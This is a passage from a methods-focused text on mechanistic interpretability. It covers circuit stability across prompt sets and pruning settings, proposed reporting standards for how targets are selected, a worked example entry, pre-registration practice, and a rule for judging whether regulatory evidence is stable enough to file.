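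Descriptions of what a circuit's parts do may be more stable than lists of its edges. In the copying task, the known mechanism uses heads that attend to the previous token and "induction heads", which find the earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed. The part of the circuits common to all five sets of prompts contained between 85% and 100% of this mechanism.

Researchers can look for stable structure by combining circuits found with different sets of prompts, but the result depends on the rule for combining them. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five circuits recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those that appeared in at least three recovered nearly all of it. Redundancy probably explains the difference. When two edges are interchangeable and some searches keep one while others keep the other, requiring an edge to appear in every circuit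 removes both.

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned one graph of feature-to-feature effects for each prompt at nine settings of the pruning thresholds, and kept only the edges that survived all nine as a consensus circuit. The circuits from different settings overlapped by about a third on average. In a test on 20 prompts, patching the components in the consensus circuit shifted the output towards another prompt's answer by an average of 19.4 logits. The average shift was 6.8 logits for random components and 34.2 for all the components kept by at least one setting.

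The consensus circuits contain parts that matter, at least for the short factual prompts tested. But all nine settings used the same scores, so an error in those scores would affect every circuit. In a smaller analysis with three settings, Parekh found a correlation of only 0.29 between how often an edge survived and an estimate of the effect of ablating it.

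## What a study should report about its choice of targets

Readers can judge how the choice of targets shaped a study's conclusions only if the study describes that choice. Researchers have proposed several partial reporting standards for interpretability, but none is generally adopted.

### Existing proposals

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a dispute over how small networks learn group operations, such as adding hours on a clock. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

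According to Lan and colleagues, the field still has no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit experiments. They call for an online platform where researchers would post replications, critiques and negative results, and gradually turn the recurring lessons into guidelines. Under one of their example guidelines, researchers would report the type of intervention, the ablation settings, the thresholds, the datasets and the code in a structured format that lets an auditor recompute the results. They wouldn't have to report how many candidates they tried.

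In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that any paper making a causal claim should list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't switch on a pathway the model normally leaves idle. None of the ten papers they read had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such sections, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it provides little evidence about the main texts. Because Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, the audits show that prominent papers omit this information, but not how often papers in general do.

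Asiaee offers a checklist of four items:

- State the population of inputs, the population of interventions and the score.
- Report a confidence sequence as well as the estimate.
- If some interventions were aimed at likely failures, report their share and confirm that the average was reweighted.
- After scanning many components, either correct for multiple comparisons or say that the intervals are optimistic because they were computed after selection.

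The last item is the only one that deals directly with the choice of targets.

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating a circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap datasets and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap and how much their error varies. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, disclose when a mechanism appears only under certain settings, and vary the strength of the intervention.

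One of their results shows why the settings matter. On the year-range task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they ran integrated gradients twice, changing how they combined scores across prompts and which replacement activations they used. One circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, with only three in common. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, so a reader could not have told from the error rates that the circuits differed.

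A study that chooses SAE features by how easy they are to interpret should also report whether the ranking is stable. The usual score comes from two language models, one that describes a feature from example texts and another that predicts the feature's activity from that description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features per experiment using different random draws of example texts. With three of four scoring methods, the top tens from two draws shared about as many features as two random sets of ten would (0.4 on average), or fewer. The average score over all features was much more stable, so reporting only averages would hide the problem. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum reporting checklist and a stability check for such scores.

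### What a reader needs to know

None of these proposals covers the whole selection step. Combining them with the errors found in earlier studies gives nine items.

| What to report | Error it can expose |
| --- | --- |
| The candidate pool and any pre-filter | The search left out components that matter, such as MLPs or rarely active features |
| The score and its formula | The score measures the wrong quantity, or underrates certain kinds of component |
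| How many candidates the researchers scored, and how many metrics and targets they tried | The reported result is the luckiest of many |
| The cut-off and when they set it | They moved the cut-off until the result looked good |
| The prompts used for selection and for measurement | The effect is inflated because the two sets overlap or share templates |
| How many estimates they checked by exact patching, including low-ranked ones | The estimate ranked important components too low |
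| The controls | Any similar intervention would have had the same effect |
| The effect and its uncertainty | The effect is too small or too uncertain to support the claim |
| What they discarded | The conclusion holds only for the prompts or runs that remain |

Li and colleagues' study of truth neurons shows that disclosure helps even when the procedure is imperfect. They give the formula for their score, the number of integration steps (20), and the rule that a neuron must stand out on at least 40% of questions. They also say that they tuned another cut-off by hand, avoiding loose settings because these included neurons whose removal damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The final sets ranged from 35 to 655 neurons. Readers can therefore see that the effects of removing neurons influenced the cut-off, and can treat the reported drops in accuracy with more caution.

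Discards can change what a result is about. For example, Mahale reports the discard rate for each metric, so readers can see that one metric is overrepresented in the remaining results.

### A worked entry

An imaginary study of subject-verb agreement could describe its selection step like this:

> The candidates are the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, and the search did not include MLPs. The metric is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Each head's score is an attribution-patching estimate of how the metric changes when the head's output comes from a sentence whose subject has the other number. This estimate is the change in activation times the gradient on the original sentence, averaged over 200 selection prompts from six templates. An earlier ranking, given in the appendix, used the probability of the correct verb. Exact patching on the selection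 prompts covered the 20 heads with the largest estimates and 20 drawn at random from the other 124. The cut-off, fixed before any exact patching, was a drop of 0.20 in the metric. Four heads met it, all from the top 20, and the largest drop among the random 20 was 0.06. The measurement set has 200 prompts from six other templates and was used for only one target, the four heads together. Patching them lowered the metric from 3.00 to 1.90, a drop of 1.10 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.35, resampling templates and then prompts), compared with a drop of 1.25 on the selection prompts. None of 1,000 random sets of four heads from the same layers produced a drop of 1.10 on the measurement prompts (*p* = 0.001). On indirect object identification (IOI), patching the four heads lowered the logit difference by 0.08. The prompt counts exclude 14 selection prompts and 11 measurement prompts on which the model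 preferred the wrong verb.

From this entry, a reader can see that the study's weakest point is its check on low-ranked heads. If 15 of the 124 low-ranked heads had effects above the cut-off, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 6% of the time. With only 144 candidates, the researchers could have patched every head exactly.

The same study could also have reported its result this way:

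> Attribution patching identified four attention heads responsible for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.25, far more than patching random heads does (*p* = 0.001).

Both numbers come from the study, but a reader can't tell that 1.25 was measured on the prompts used to select the heads, or that the drop on new prompts was 1.10. The word "responsible" suggests that the four heads account for the whole logit difference, but almost two thirds of it remained when the researchers patched them on new prompts. The reader also can't tell whether the search covered MLPs, whether the random heads came from the same layers, or whether the selected heads affect other tasks. The same two sentences could describe a study that tried ten metrics and adjusted its cut-off after seeing the effects.

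### Pre-registration

Researchers who say they fixed the cut-off in advance are more convincing if they recorded it at the time. Pre-registration means committing to a plan before seeing the data that will test it. The practice is still unusual in interpretability, but several studies from 2026 show how it can work.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied cases where a language model writes a plus sign instead of a minus sign, or the reverse, in an otherwise correct calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers, a direction to subtract from the activations, and the results that would count as a pass. They froze these choices in version control and then scored 2,253 new cases once. Of 29 registered checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six that failed.

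The frozen list kept the researchers from changing targets later. In Phi-4, layer 34 stands out when the old and new cases are combined, but they did not add it because it wasn't on the list. Their intervention on Phi-4 changed almost none of the wrong signs, even though the sign decision seemed as clearly located in that model as in the others. Researchers free to keep looking for a better layer might never have reported that failure.

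A small sample gives an imprecise estimate even when the study is pre-registered. In Llama-3.3-70B, the intervention flipped 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in held-out calculus problems (93%), with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to nearly 100%.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's pretraining, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the measurement or intervention fails a validity check, and it never counts as a pass. The researchers also set aside three random seeds for a later replication and have not looked at their results. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) adds the outcomes of its registered follow-ups without editing the original rules, and lists the analyses the researchers thought of afterwards. It also reports that they discarded the first version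 of one dataset before scoring because its positions were unevenly distributed.

Before running the main analysis, Mahale wrote two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Mahale also logged whether each later change to the plan came before or after seeing the result it affected. But a registered test can still mislead. Mahale had registered a comparison of how often two circuits lead to different claims with how often they differ in whether they answer a prompt correctly. The gap was 33 points, above the registered threshold of 10. Among circuits of equal size, however, the gap fell below the threshold at six of ten sizes and was negative at five of those six. Mahale therefore reports both analyses.

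Readers also need to be able to check when a plan was made. A copy in a public registry is stronger evidence of this than a version-control commit, because whoever makes the commit can set its date.

### When a claim is stable enough to file

Mahale proposes a stricter rule for evidence that companies submit to regulators. The company lists every defensible combination of analysis choices, with a citation for each option, and publishes a fixed program that turns each resulting circuit into a claim. The evidence is fit for filing if

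$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where π\* is the share of combinations that support the most common claim and α is the tolerated disagreement. With a tolerance of 10%, at least 90% must agree. The regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct.

Mahale's claims about IOI circuits fail this test even at a tolerance of 20%. The simplest type of claim had only two possible versions, and the more common one had a share of only 72.9%.

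The rule is better at rejecting fragile claims than at approving sound ones. The company draws up the list, so it can change the verdict by leaving out inconvenient options. If 70 of 100 combinations support a claim, dropping 15 that don't raises the share from 70% to 82%. A company could also make the claim vaguer until nearly every circuit fits it, or consider only very large circuits, which all led to the same claim in Mahale's analysis. And if every combination shares an error, they can all support a false claim.

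### The case against heavy requirements

Much interpretability research is exploratory, and researchers planning their tests can't anticipate what they will find. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in the IOI circuit because removing the Name Movers did surprisingly little damage. If they had been allowed to report only the tests they had planned, readers might not have heard about the backups.

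Lan and colleagues discuss related objections: that standards would restrict researchers, that it is too early to set them, and that methods change too fast. They reply that guidelines should set only minimal requirements and stay open to revision, and that general techniques such as patching and steering are likely to last. They also cite a precedent from biology, a 2001 standard that specifies the minimum information needed to interpret and reproduce experiments that measure gene activity. These arguments are convincing for items that take a sentence to report, but less so for items that require new experiments.

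Most of the nine items only require researchers to write down what they did, but controls can take far more computation. Testing 1,000 random sets on 200 prompts takes 200,000 patched runs, which is manageable for GPT-2 small but not for a very large model. Using 99 random sets reduces this to 19,800 runs but raises the smallest possible *p*-value from 0.001 to 0.01.

Researchers can bootstrap a circuit with little extra compute if the score is an average over prompts, as in attribution patching. They can save each prompt's scores and resample those without running the model again. ACDC requires repeating the search for every resample, because each deletion depends on earlier ones.

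The most serious objection is that a study can complete a checklist and still use the wrong metric. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they give an invented example in which researchers use activation patching to find the parts of a medical model that flag signs of a heart attack. An auditor confirms that the prompts are realistic and reproduces the main results. But the study's only metric was the probability of the label "urgent", and several of the components it identified have no effect, or a negative one, on the logit difference. A complete report doesn't prevent this mistake, but it lets a reader notice it.

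Checking the code doesn't fully solve the problem either. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research by running its code and checking, among other things, whether each code block runs without error and whether the results are stable across runs. The faulty ablation code that Huang found, which zeroed the wrong part of the attention block, could have passed both checks.

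A reasonable compromise is to label results as exploratory or confirmatory and apply the heavier requirements only to the confirmatory ones. A result is confirmatory if the researchers fixed the target, metric, prompts and analysis before seeing the measurement data. All other results are exploratory, and for these the researchers need only say roughly what they tried. In the imaginary study, the drop of 1.10 is confirmatory. If the researchers then noticed that two of the four heads attend to the subject of the sentence, that finding would be exploratory, and they could test it on new prompts or leave it for someone else to test.

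Agarwal and colleagues do this with a sixth model, which has 675 billion parameters. Interventions would have taken too much computation, so they measured only where in the network the model settles on a sign, and they labelled the result exploratory. In 39 of 51 errors, this happened late, as in the smaller models. This suggests that the pattern may extend to larger models, but it is not evidence that changing those layers would correct the errors.

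The label should appear wherever the claim does, including the abstract. A paper that calls a finding exploratory in its methods section but states it as fact in the abstract will mislead anyone who reads only the abstract.
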